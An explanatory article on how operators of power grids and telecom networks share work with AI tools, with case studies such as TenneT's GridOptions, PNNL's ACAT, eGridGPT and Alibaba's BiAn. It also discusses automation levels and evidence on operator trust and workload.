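# Human-AI interaction in the operation of power and telecom networks

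## What do network operators do, and which parts can AI take over?

Operators monitor and control power grids and telecom networks in real time, day and night. In power, they work in the control rooms of grid companies. A company that runs a high-voltage grid is usually called a transmission system operator (TSO). In telecom, they work in a network operations centre (NOC), where engineers monitor and repair a telecom or data network. Software has done part of this work for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) now does more of it. AI identifies the likely cause of a fault, proposes ways to relieve an overloaded line, and in a few narrow tasks makes the repair itself. Human-AI interaction in network operation concerns how people and these systems share the work, and how that affects the people.

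### When a power line trips

Suppose a town draws its electricity through two parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW. A line that carries too much heats up, sags towards the ground and may short-circuit. Together the lines could carry 200 MW, but only 100 MW is safe, because either line may fail at any moment and shift the whole flow to the other. At a total of 140 MW, each line carries 70 MW and is within its limit, but losing one would put all 140 MW on the other, 40% above its limit. Engineers call this state congestion, and they also use the word for a forecast overload. The N-1 rule is meant to prevent such overloads by requiring the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element.

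Now suppose the town draws 90 MW, which satisfies the rule, and lightning strikes one of the lines. A protective relay automatically disconnects that line in a fraction of a second. The other line now carries 90 MW, just below its limit, and every customer still has power, but one more fault would black out the town. Under European rules, a TSO whose grid no longer meets the N-1 rule must start remedial actions "as soon as reasonably practicable", according to the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*. A remedial action is any step that relieves a problem on the grid, such as switching at a substation or changing a power plant's output.

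Finding a good corrective action is the skilled part of the job. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes from inside RTE, the French transmission system operator, how this is done. Operators think of possible actions mainly from experience, test them by hand in a simulator and carry out one that works. They can reconnect lines to reroute the flow, change production, cut consumption by a few percent or draw on batteries. Switching is quick, but a power plant may need hours to start, so operators have to begin some actions before the problem occurs.

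In the example, the operator could meet the N-1 rule again by closing a 60 MW connection to a neighbouring substation and asking a plant in the town for 30 MW. The town then needs only 60 MW from outside, which either the surviving line or the new connection can carry alone. If the plant fails instead, 90 MW comes in over both, and neither exceeds its limit if the power splits evenly.

On a real grid, operators do not always have time for this. On 21 June 2024, at 12:09, a high-voltage line in Montenegro short-circuited through plants growing beneath it, as Balkan Green Energy News reported in *Overgrown vegetation caused Balkans blackout on June 21*. Neighbouring lines took up the flow without overloads. According to the outlet's earlier article, *Balkans blackout on June 21 occurred after two overhead lines tripped*, a line between Albania and Greece failed at 12:22, and at 12:24 several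 more disconnected one after another. Voltage collapsed across much of Albania, Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina and part of Croatia.

Operators had 13 minutes between the two faults. *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2024), from ENTSO-E, the association of European TSOs, reports that the day-ahead and intraday analyses had shown no critical outage. A quicker search for remedial actions might not have saved the grid, because the final report names seven direct causes that had to coincide, according to *ENTSO-e publishes final report on the June 21. 2024. Incident* (2025) from CGES, the Montenegrin TSO.

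### When a router fails

For telecom, the best public record of an ordinary incident comes from Alibaba Cloud. Although it is a cloud provider, its network operations center (NOC) looks after a worldwide network and does the same kind of work as a phone company's. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes the time-stamped log of one incident on this live network.

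At 01:08 the monitoring system detected heavy packet loss in a data centre, meaning that much of the data sent there was not arriving. Over the next six minutes it reported unstable links between core routers (the devices that direct the main traffic) and then a router that had stopped responding. Tens of high-risk alarms came in. The engineers first suspected a software update, but abandoned that explanation at 01:18 after checking the update history. They then examined the pattern of lost traffic, called in more colleagues, and shortly before 01:27 settled on one router as the cause. Test traffic confirmed that a neighbouring device was not responsible. They isolated the router so that it no longer handled traffic, and closed the incident 22 minutes after the first alarm.

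Diagnosis took most of that time, partly because of the number of alarms. Faults also spread from device to device, so quite different causes can produce nearly the same alarms, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *PropLLM* (2026). At Alibaba, a single incident can affect hundreds of devices and produce 8,000 log entries. Yang, Hu and colleagues, another team at Alibaba, found in *SkyNet* (2025) that experienced operators diagnose a failure quickly when they face no more than about 20 alarms.

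Most faults are repaired by predefined rules without an operator, which is called self-healing. Wang and colleagues count 2,377 anomalies in a typical week that the system repairs by itself and 202 that go to the operators. For example, if a device loses packets while its twin in the same group works normally and can carry the traffic, the system isolates the faulty device. Operators therefore handle almost only the cases that no rule could resolve.

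### Four stages a machine can take over

In both stories, someone or something gathers information, works out what it means, chooses an action and carries it out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), the standard account of automation, is built on these four stages. A machine can do none, some or all of the work at each stage, and its share can differ from stage to stage. The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does across all four.

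In the power example, instruments already gather the measurements and a simulator helps with the analysis, while the operator chooses the action and gives the order. AI software that analyses the situation and proposes remedial actions but leaves the decision to the operator is a decision-support tool. Under human approval, the software can also operate the switches, but only after a person agrees. Under human supervision, it acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene.

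Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes people's work rather than just reducing it. They proposed judging a design chiefly by its effects on people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the network, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Complacency is a form of over-reliance, which means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong automated advice or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work.

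### Modes for grids, levels for telecom

Each sector has since drawn up its own scale. The most explicit one for grids comes from AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI in power, rail and air traffic control. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three modes.

- In assistance, which they call "AI-assisted full human control", the machine gathers and combines information and may suggest decisions. The operator carries out every action. GridOptions, an early AI tool in a TSO's control room, works in this mode.
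- In teaming, or joint decision-making, the AI and the operator can each observe, decide and act independently. They must keep each other informed of who is doing what. The mode also leaves room for human approval, with advice that the operator accepts, rejects or changes.
- Under full AI control the operator directs a set of autonomous functions, each simple enough to understand from outside, and ideally never reaches into them. When something breaks, however, the operator must be able to take over in fine detail.

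The framework is a design proposal, not a result from trials. The people who proposed it, some of whom work for TSOs, think a tool should prove reliable in the assistance mode before anyone tries the other modes.

Telecom companies use a scale of automation levels from TM Forum, their industry association. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides network operation into the same four stages under other names and adds a fifth, intent, which means setting the goal. The table shows who does what at each level.

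| Level | Gathering information | Analysis | Decision | Execution | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | people | people | people | people | people |
| 1, assisted | both | people | people | both | people |
| 2, partial | both | both | people | system | people |
| 3, conditional | system | both | both | system | people |
| 4, high | system | system | system | system | both |
| 5, full | system | system | system | system | system |

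Up to level 4, a rating applies only to selected scenarios, each covering one kind of task in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. Australia's NBN Co reached level 4 in June 2026 for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades wireless service. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), an AI agent predicts the trouble, finds the cause and carries out a fix, which it can also undo, with no person involved "in the standard operational flow". People still set the objective. For exceptions, the cases outside that flow, none of the 50 telecom companies that the research firm TeckNexus follows has removed the human reviewer.

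Claims about whole companies deserve more caution. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at level 3 or above overall, and TM Forum places most companies between levels 2 and 3. An Accenture study put 79% at level 0 or 1. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026) reports both figures, which are unlikely to both be right if the levels meant the same thing in both studies. TM Forum has found its own assessment tool too subjective.

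The two scales also automate tasks in nearly opposite orders. On the telecom scale, the machine takes over execution early, and at level 2 it carries out what people have decided. In the assistance mode for grids, the machine analyses and proposes actions, and a person carries them out. Neither arrangement is simply more automated, so a single number for the level of automation would hide the difference.

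Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of autonomy ladders in general in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*. They separate how a system reasons from how much authority it has. Google's B4, a controller that steers traffic between data centres, optimises for fixed objectives and acts on its own within its scope. A language-model assistant that drafts configuration changes may draw on much richer knowledge but have no authority to apply them.

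### Four kinds of software and their errors

The type of automation used in a stage matters as much as which stage is automated. Rule-based automation only follows the rules it is given, so it fails in situations that the people who wrote them did not foresee. Yang and colleagues describe an incident in which half the cables at a data centre's internet entrance failed at once and set off more than 10,000 alarms within minutes, and no rule matched. The operators saw packet loss on several devices and isolated them, following standard procedure, but this had no effect. The actual problem was congestion on the cables that still worked. An alarm had reported the congestion at the start, but it was buried among the others, and the repair took several hours.

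Optimisation software searches for the best action within an explicit model of the network and its limits. Engineers can inspect the model, and Zhang and colleagues consider such controllers easier to audit than learned ones for some tasks. Errors typically come from the model or the data. For example, a plan may be optimal for the grid shown in the database but wrong for the real one because a switch is in a different position. Another weakness is that the grid tools Marot and colleagues knew in 2020 solved for one moment at a time, so operators had to work out for themselves how each action would affect the grid some hours later.

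A machine-learned recommender bases its suggestions on past or simulated cases. It answers fast and may find actions that nobody wrote down, but it can fail without warning when the network no longer resembles those cases. Marot and colleagues observe that renewable energy now changes how power grids behave even within a year, so familiar remedies may stop working. Such a recommender is also hard to check in advance. Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, argue that nobody can derive a neural network's behaviour from its parts, so the remaining options are statistical testing and a trusted backup that takes over when a monitor detects danger.

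Large language models read alarms, manuals and old incident reports as text and reply in text. An agent built on one can also call other software and work through several steps. The models' typical error is a false answer that is fluent and specific. Yang and colleagues chose not to rely on language models for severe failures, partly because a wrong diagnosis could make operators start over, and partly because the network's devices write about ten million log entries every 15 minutes.

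Wang and colleagues, at the same company and in the same year, did put a language-model assistant, BiAn, into service. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because BiAn ranks a shortlist of about six suspect devices from older monitoring software and gives reasons, and the operators decide. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar division of work for agents that change the network, in which the model drafts the change and separate software checks it, authorises it and can reverse it.

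When no rule matches, the operator at least knows that the system has no answer, but a confident explanation that names the wrong router gives no sign that it is wrong.

### Where power and telecom part ways

A mistake on a grid takes physical effect at once. In May 2021, someone at the Rogowiec substation in Poland caused a short circuit by operating an earthing switch wrongly. Ten generating units at the Bełchatów power plant tripped and the system lost 3,322 MW, according to *Final report local power grid incident Rogowiec Poland substation 17 May 2021*, from ACER, the EU agency of energy regulators. Returning the switch to its earlier position does not restart the units. Recovery also took time after the Balkan collapse, when TSOs needed almost three hours to restore the high-voltage grid.

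Telecom engineers can often undo a mistake more easily than power grid operators can. If they isolate the wrong router, they can return it to service, and if a new configuration causes problems, they can usually reload the old one, unless the change has cut the connection they use to reach the device. They also make far more changes, such as software upgrades, patches and new routes. Sifakis and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which one engineer writes a script, others review it and someone applies it to the live network. They point out that errors can occur at every step. At Alibaba, network changes caused 16.7% of failures, while hardware faults, the largest group, caused 42.6%.

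The workforce differs as well. Grid operators in Europe and North America need a certificate before they run a desk, and Marot and colleagues report that even a trained operator can need months to learn a different part of the grid. Much of an operator's knowledge is local, such as which lines matter on a hot afternoon and which remedy worked last time. That knowledge is hard to replace at short notice if an AI tool fails.

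These differences probably explain part of why two research groups want different levels of automation. Marot and colleagues reject a fully autonomous grid because they think only people can reasonably answer for such a system today, and they want an assistant that strengthens the operator. Sifakis and colleagues, most of whom work at the equipment maker Huawei, want agents to replace people in running telecom networks. The groups' interests also differ, since a TSO answers for blackouts and a manufacturer sells automation. Even in the Huawei design, people can take full control whenever they judge it necessary, but this is of little use unless they still know how to run the network by hand.

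## What changes for power grid operators who receive AI advice?

At least three grid companies now use AI in daily operation: Swissgrid in Switzerland, TenneT in the Netherlands and the California Independent System Operator (CAISO). At TenneT and CAISO, the AI gives advice, mostly about the next day. Swissgrid's software also began by giving advice, but operators hardly used it, and it now acts without waiting for them.

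### What control rooms use in 2026

Swissgrid's Optimizer software manages control energy, the extra or reduced production that the company calls on at short notice when generation and consumption don't match. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* gives the company's own account. The first version only made recommendations. Operators had activated control energy for decades and doubted that a machine could do it better, and using the tool also took a lot of their time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help, which raised the usage rate. Then, between January and May 2025, the team automated the tool so that it forecasts the need, picks the cheapest offers and activates them. Operators now check the results regularly. Steiner gives no figures for savings, errors or interventions. The report that operators avoided the advisory version is probably the more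 reliable part of the account, since a company has little reason to invent such a problem.

CAISO uses language-model agents to review planned outages. Owners of power plants and lines must ask before they take equipment out of service, and reviewers check whether the grid can do without it. As coordinator for much of the western United States, CAISO receives more than 500 requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages every day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that the agents now analyse the next day's 500-odd requests in under eight minutes each night. They compare each request with past outages and flag anomalies. Other agents answer questions about procedures, with citations, and monitor critical outages as conditions change. Reviewers start the day with the finished analysis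 and still make the final decision.

Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO, reports its speed but not how many problems it misses or how many of the 40 hours it saves. CAISO expected the system to speed up the checking of requests if the prototype met its performance targets, according to its *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes how CAISO's operators tested the four agents separately before combining them, to catch false answers early. When an audience asked how to catch events that a model overlooks, part of the answer was that a person remains as a second line of defence. That works only if reviewers keep reading the requests that the software did not flag.

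Planners at two European TSOs are evaluating an optimiser from Elia Group, a Belgian-German grid company, that looks for helpful switching actions. Planners in Germany have about 45 minutes to find such actions by hand, and their Belgian colleagues aim for less than 30. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, conclude that software must deliver its proposals within 15 minutes to leave people time to review them. That review includes checks for short circuits and dynamic stability, which the optimiser does not perform.

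Tools such as GridCompanion, an assistant that the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented in April 2026, are still further from daily use. According to the German electrical engineering association VDE (2026), GridCompanion supports the control room's analyses without intervening in the grid and runs entirely on the grid company's own computers. In the United States, Siemens Energy and the Orlando Utilities Commission are working with two research partners on software that ranks switching options for operators. POWER magazine reports that the project won federal support in July 2026 for a first phase meant to produce a prototype and show whether operators will accept the software's recommendations.

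### How GridOptions finds its plans

TenneT's GridOptions advises operators on how to relieve congestion by changing how lines connect inside substations. It is the best example of how advice changes the work, because its developers have described both the software and its users.

Suppose lines A and B each bring 60 MW into a substation, and lines C and D carry the 120 MW away. All four meet on two busbars, thick conductors joined by a switch called a coupler. Electricity divides between C and D according to how easily it flows along each route, so C might carry 80 MW and D only 40 MW. If C's limit is 70 MW, it is overloaded. The operator can put A and C on one busbar, B and D on the other, and open the coupler. Each outgoing line then carries 60 MW, as long as the inflows stay the same. This costs almost nothing, whereas the operator would have to pay a power plant to change its output.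 But splitting the busbars makes the substation less robust, because C gets no power from the substation if A fails.

Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covered nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid. Land there is relatively cheap and many solar parks have asked for connections, so power flows in new patterns. The software scores each plan for the day on five objectives:

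- the highest line loading with all equipment in service
- the highest line loading after the worst single failure
- the number of times at which the configuration changes
- the number of open couplers
- the amount of switching needed to get from one configuration to the next.

Only the first two concern the limits of the grid. The others keep the plan simple for the people who must carry it out.

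The program first uses a fast approximation to calculate the line loadings for every permitted configuration in every hour of the next day. It keeps configurations that stay within the limits for many hours in a row. It then treats the day as a route map, in which each point is one configuration at one hour. Each step to the next hour has a penalty that combines the five objectives, and the route with the lowest total penalty is a plan for the whole day. There is no agreed way to weigh an open coupler against, say, 1% less loading, so the program repeats the search with many randomly chosen weightings. Finally, it groups similar plans, picks a few from each group and recalculates them with the simulator that TenneT uses in normal operations.

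This yields about 20 to 30 plans a day, with different trade-offs between the objectives. In the first deployment, however, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist instead of a new set every evening, because the calculation took too long and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can apply it. The software recalculated the effects of these plans for each day's forecast, and the developers revised the list about once a month after going through new plans with the operators.

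Simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20% compared with no switching. Viebahn and colleagues also found them significantly better than the plans operators often consider, but give no figures. GridOptions is optimisation software because of its methods, not a machine-learned recommender, although TenneT calls it an AI tool. Operators' opinions of it may therefore not apply to a neural network or a language model.

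A shortlist can also leave out good plans without the operator noticing. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) used TenneT's data to test a method that finds all the best trade-offs within set limits on switching. For a highly congested day, the method took less than three minutes once the line loadings had been calculated. It found plans that removed every forecast overload with little switching. An evolutionary search, which improves plans by random variation, missed them. The study did not compare the method with GridOptions, and its line loadings came from the fast approximation, which does not check voltage or stability.

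### Why the best score does not settle the choice

Every switching action wears the equipment and carries a small risk of failure or human error, as Groeneveld and colleagues explain, so operators do not choose a plan by its loading alone. In one of Elia Group's test cases, the overloads on the lines added up to 2,637 MW before optimisation. The best plan reduced them to 905 MW by disconnecting two lines and splitting two substations. Another plan reduced them to 918 MW without splitting any substations. The difference of 13 MW barely exceeds the usual forecast error, and Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut expect that operators would prefer the simpler plan.

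In the other test case, no single line disconnection or substation split helped, but combinations of them reduced the overloads from 1,269 MW to about 160 MW. An operator who tries one action at a time would probably give up before finding such a combination, which is the clearest argument for letting software do the search. However, each case covers only one moment of one past day.

Another team from Elia Group and TenneT showed proposed grid configurations to experts at European TSOs and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026) lists the constraints they compiled from the answers for future software, including safe voltage angles and coordination with neighbouring grids. Operators have to remember any of these constraints that their software doesn't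 yet include.

### From opening the tool to reading the switching actions

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) recorded three TenneT operators using GridOptions in the control room and divided their work into 20 steps, which are grouped in the table.

| Steps | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | decides to check the next day for congestion, opens the tool, decides which day and data version to use, and loads the data |
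| 5–7 | looks at the default plan, identifies the congested hours and decides to look closer |
| 8–10 | opens a detailed table and sees which lines or transformers are overloaded, and by how much |
| 11–13 | decides that remedial actions are needed, adds the tool's plans to the overview and looks at them |
| 14–15 | picks the best plan and decides to check it in detail |
| 16–18 | opens the detailed table for that plan and checks the loading of individual elements |
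| 19–20 | opens a drawing of the substation and reads which switches to operate |

The default plan keeps all couplers closed, and operators prefer it whenever it is feasible.

GridOptions automates the search for remedial actions and the trial calculations, both of which operators at RTE did by hand. Its developers count 20 steps in the process, of which seven are decisions, and the operator makes all seven. The operator also still diagnoses the problem before looking at any proposed solution.

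After step 20, the operator still has to organise the switching with colleagues in the control room, at substations or at other companies, partly by telephone. The next day may also differ from the forecast. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a design thesis based on observation at TenneT, describes operators who then have to search several separate systems for a remedy under time pressure. GridOptions cannot take in an operator's objection or counter-proposal. The thesis explores designs in which it could.

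### What the eight operators' scores mean

All eight senior operators who used GridOptions took part in the 2025 evaluation, one at a time, in the real control room. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Score | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0.0 | 3 |

The task-success test had 11 sub-tasks, and no operator failed any of them. Four operators completed them all without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings near the end, and two needed help more often. The test measured whether operators could find the right control on the screen at each point, so a high score shows that they can use the tool but not that they choose good plans with it.

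The trust score comes from a questionnaire about AI decision-support tools. The operators had little experience with such tools and were neutral about relying on AI, but thought it could help in their work. Viebahn and colleagues call the group rather conservative. People's questionnaire answers may differ from what they do when a recommendation looks odd at the end of a long shift.

The workload and usability scores are weaker evidence. They come from only three operators. The evaluators chose two because they had done so well on the sub-tasks, and the third, who had done less well, as a check. Each operator did a few general tasks at their own pace. The workload score of exactly zero suggests that these tasks were easy, but it is not good evidence that congestion management with GridOptions takes no effort. The least favourable usability answers, at 3 to 4 out of 5, were about how well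 the tool's functions are integrated.

In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the last two steps because they already knew which switches the plan required. This shortcut is understandable when the shortlist is fixed, and it saves time as long as they remember the switches correctly.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that no session included a poor recommendation or a stressful situation, and that the operators made too few mistakes to show how well they recover from them. The study also had no comparison group solving the same problems without GridOptions. It therefore doesn't show whether the tool leads operators to better or faster decisions, or whether they would notice bad advice. Viebahn also led the developers' description of the tool, so the evaluation was not independent.

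### One engineer's trial of ACAT

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) compares operators' work with and without advice from ACAT, the "AI-Based Contingency Action Tool", which proposes remedial actions when the grid does not meet the N-1 rule. The test took place at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), the US government laboratory that developed the tool, in a realistic replica of a control room.

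ACAT uses a neural network trained on simulations of a standard 118-node test grid under many levels of demand and generation, and on the problems that arose in them. When a new problem occurs, an algorithm compares the grid with known stable states and works out a series of steps towards one of them. The neural network then checks whether those steps would cause further problems. The result appears as text on a large screen, and the operator can ignore it.

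*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of ACAT with only one participant, because of the pandemic and the time the study required. He was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time control rooms. After a day of training, he solved seven problems (three easy, three medium and one hard), each with and without ACAT on different days. The researchers recorded how long he took, how much he changed on the grid and which violations remained. He also filled in questionnaires on trust and workload and wore a chest harness that measured variation in the time between heartbeats, which falls as mental effort rises.

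Four of the seven problems took him longer with ACAT. The largest slowdown was from about 8 minutes to about 15. He solved the other three faster with ACAT, one of them from memory. The overall difference in time was not statistically significant. His heartbeat indicated more effort with ACAT in three problems and less in one, and the data for the other three were mixed or unusable. His own workload ratings hardly differed. In five of the seven problems, he trusted ACAT less than the written procedures on every aspect of the questionnaire, with averages of about 2 out of 5 for ACAT and 3 for the procedures.

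His complaints explain much of this. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could use it. It too often proposed cutting off customers, which operators do only as a last resort, and he solved every problem without doing so. It rarely suggested raising generation and never suggested switching lines or starting idle power plants. He said interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem himself, and in many cases he disregarded it.

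Wenskovitch and colleagues nevertheless think that ACAT sometimes helped. In one medium problem he made much smaller changes to the grid with it, and his penalty score was 182, compared with 369 without it. But he had already solved that problem once, and in a repeat without ACAT his score also improved, to 285, so practice probably accounts for part of the gain.

In another problem, he found a solution that removed all violations in the test simulation. On the console that represented the real grid, he left out one of the actions because he was confident that the rest would be enough, but violations remained. Advice and a successful simulation do not help if the operator then carries out a different set of actions.

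A single participant cannot show how operators in general would respond, and the different receptions of ACAT and GridOptions have several possible causes. ACAT was an early prototype, whereas TenneT had involved its operators throughout the development of GridOptions. GridOptions users also plan the evening before, while the procedures in the ACAT study allowed only 15 minutes to correct the more serious voltage problems. Wenskovitch and colleagues seem right to conclude that better explanations would not have been enough, because the recommendations themselves had to improve.

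PNNL has since turned to language models. Khuhro reports that its researchers found the models made up categories of data and sometimes failed to follow instructions. In PNNL's current design, an agent follows the steps a human operator would take, such as checking for overloads and voltage problems. It leaves the calculations to conventional software and checks each recommendation against the N-1 rule. According to AZoM, PNNL and Amazon Web Services have so far only announced plans to test AI tools in the laboratory's control room on scenarios such as severe weather and attacks on the grid.

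### eGridGPT: a language model checked by a simulator

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory in the United States, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, has designed eGridGPT around a similar idea (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). The operator asks a question in ordinary language, and the language model interprets it together with live measurements and drafts possible actions. A digital twin, a simulation model that uses the latest data from the real grid, tests these actions before the operator sees them. The operator then assesses those that work and can add complications, such as a failure of communication equipment. After another round of simulation, the software removes any option that could cause serious disruption and shows the rest. The operator makes the final decision, and eGridGPT cannot carry it out.

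The simulation is meant to catch the language model's false answers, and can reject an action that would overload a line. It offers less protection if the model's proposed actions address the wrong question, and none if the best action was not among them. A simulation that does not match the real grid could also approve a harmful action.

Choi and colleagues report only one result, and it concerns office work. The same substation often has one name in the control room's model of the grid and another in the model for long-term planning, and staff can take weeks to match them. The language model matched the names within a minute, and a simulation based on its matches gave results close to those from the control room's own model. This is useful, but the test did not involve operators making decisions under pressure. The design also includes testing eGridGPT on the certification exam for US system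 operators, but the 2024 report gives no score.

The developers have since concentrated on alarms, which can arrive at a rate of 1,000 an hour. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* presents a tool that summarises them and proposes next steps, to which the operator answers yes or no. In his example, the proposals include restarting a communication link, repeating a power-flow calculation and changing the output of power plants. The last of these changes the real grid, so approving it carelessly is more serious than carelessly approving the calculation, which wastes only a little time.

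Neither Kroposki nor Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, reports a test with operators. Choi lists several obstacles to adoption. Confidentiality agreements prevent grid data from being used for training, security rules prevent the software from running in the cloud, and extreme situations may arise that were not in the model's training data. Kroposki notes that operators need help most in emergencies, which have the fewest past examples to learn from.

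## What changes for network engineers who work with an AI assistant?

In telecom, as in power, AI mostly advises people. According to Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, the industry is deploying AI agents to analyse network data, identify faults and recommend actions, but letting them decide and act without people remains a longer-term ambition. Some companies already allow this for narrow tasks.

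### What telecom companies use in 2026

Deutsche Telekom lets an AI agent, RAN Guardian, adjust its German mobile network when large crowds gather. Such agents detect public events and surges in traffic, then reallocate capacity or change settings, according to RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom pushes AI at MWC 2026* (2026). Deutsche Telekom (2026) reports that RAN Guardian went live in November 2025 and triggered more than 100 corrections at Christmas markets in its first month. In the following carnival season, it identified about 130 events, checked the 611 mobile sites that covered them, and adjusted only the five that reached peak load.

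Deutsche Telekom says managing a major event takes about a minute instead of hours, but does not explain which tasks it counted. It planned to release a broader system, MINDR, later in 2026 to diagnose and correct faults across the whole network. Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, reports that the company still requires human approval for critical changes.

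TM Forum's *How multi-agent AI is transforming network fault repair* describes how AI agents at China Mobile's branch in Zhejiang province can handle a fault from the first alarm to the repair. Software groups related alarms and links them to the equipment involved. A language model trained on more than 100,000 texts about faults then looks for the cause, and experts can add steps to its reasoning in ordinary language. The system proposes a repair and tests it on a digital twin before changing the live network. It can carry out the repair itself if a command is enough to fix the fault. In one scenario, a mobile cell goes out of service because a circuit board in the transmission equipment has lost power. One agent connects the cell's alarm to the board's, and another sends the command that switches the board back on.

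TM Forum reports that locating a break in a fibre cable now takes two minutes instead of two hours, though a crew still has to drive out and mend the cable. It also claims a saving of 2,250 person-days in Zhejiang, roughly a year's work for ten people. TM Forum runs the programme that the project belongs to, and it gives no method for these figures or description of the faults. The 83% cut in service interruptions that it claims is probably not a separate measurement across many faults, because it matches the drop from two hours to 20 minutes that TM Forum gives for restoring a batch of 100 services.

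iTnews' *TPG Telecom wants customer-triggered AI agents* reports that TPG Telecom in Australia uses AI agents to help its call centre work out why a customer's service is poor. The agents compare network measurements with recent incidents, changes and complaints. They then give call-centre staff an explanation to pass on and give the company suggestions for fixing the network. TPG says that in the groups where it uses the agents, about 40% fewer customers left. That figure doesn't measure how often the suggested fixes were right.

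Vodafone Germany is still at the planning stage. It wants AI to analyse network disruptions and develop solutions, and will cut about 2,300 jobs over two financial years, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (7-13 Nov 2026)* (2026). The company is also merging parts of sales and customer service, so it is unclear from the total how many network engineers it expects AI to replace.

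Some decisions in a mobile network must be made too fast for a person to approve them. For each radio transmission, a base station chooses how densely to pack the data. If it packs too much, the phone can't decode the data, and packing too little wastes capacity. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI Agents for Autonomous Networks*, describe an agent that makes this choice in under 10 milliseconds. It delivered 4% more data than the usual method, and fixed rules keep it within the radio standard. An engineer can state a new goal in words, which a language model turns into weights for the agent's decisions. The engineer then chooses between speed and reliability, for example, instead of tuning individual settings.

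### How BiAn ranks the suspects

The most detailed account of engineers working with an AI assistant on a live network comes from Alibaba Cloud. Its assistant, BiAn, starts a five-step process once self-healing has failed and the monitoring system has picked about six suspect devices.

1. Eleven monitoring tools supply alerts. For each tool, a language-model agent condenses the alerts about each device into a short summary, which makes 66 summaries for six devices.
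2. Seven other agents examine each device, each looking for one kind of trouble, such as congestion or a connection that keeps dropping and returning. They follow the operators' own written procedures.
3. Another agent compares the devices and gives each a score for how likely it is to be the cause. The scores add up to 1. If one device clearly stands out, BiAn stops here.
4. Otherwise, BiAn drops the least suspicious devices and adds two kinds of information about the rest: how they connect to each other, and when each alert began. Because faults spread, a device that sits between other troubled devices, or whose alerts came first, becomes more suspicious.
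5. BiAn makes this final assessment three times, averages the rankings and shows the operators a ranked list with reasons.

BiAn has to repeat the scoring because a language model can give different scores for the same data. Suppose device A scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 in three runs, and device B scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. B has the higher average score, 0.47 against 0.43, but only because of one unusual run. A ranked first in the other two runs and has the better average rank, 1.3 against 1.7, so BiAn puts A at the top.

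Wang and colleagues first let BiAn's agents plan their own analysis. The agents repeated the same actions in loops, failed to stop, or collected so much material that their performance fell. The team then fixed the steps in advance and modelled them on how operators investigate, so BiAn mostly does what an operator with enough time to read everything would do.

BiAn assumes that a single device caused the incident, and it can't yet handle faults in the links between devices. It also misses faults that set off no alerts. The monitoring system's shortlist omits the faulty device about 1% of the time, and in those cases BiAn's list omits it too.

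### Which minutes of the router incident BiAn could save

The 22-minute router failure happened before Alibaba Cloud introduced BiAn, so the team later replayed it. BiAn ranked the faulty router first after 28 seconds. It had found four kinds of anomaly on that router and three on the neighbouring one, which it ranked second.

Comparing BiAn's 28 seconds with the engineers' 22 minutes overstates BiAn's advantage, because the engineers' time includes confirming the diagnosis and isolating the router, which BiAn does not do. The engineers took almost 17 minutes from their first notification to settle on the router, then nearly four more for those two steps.

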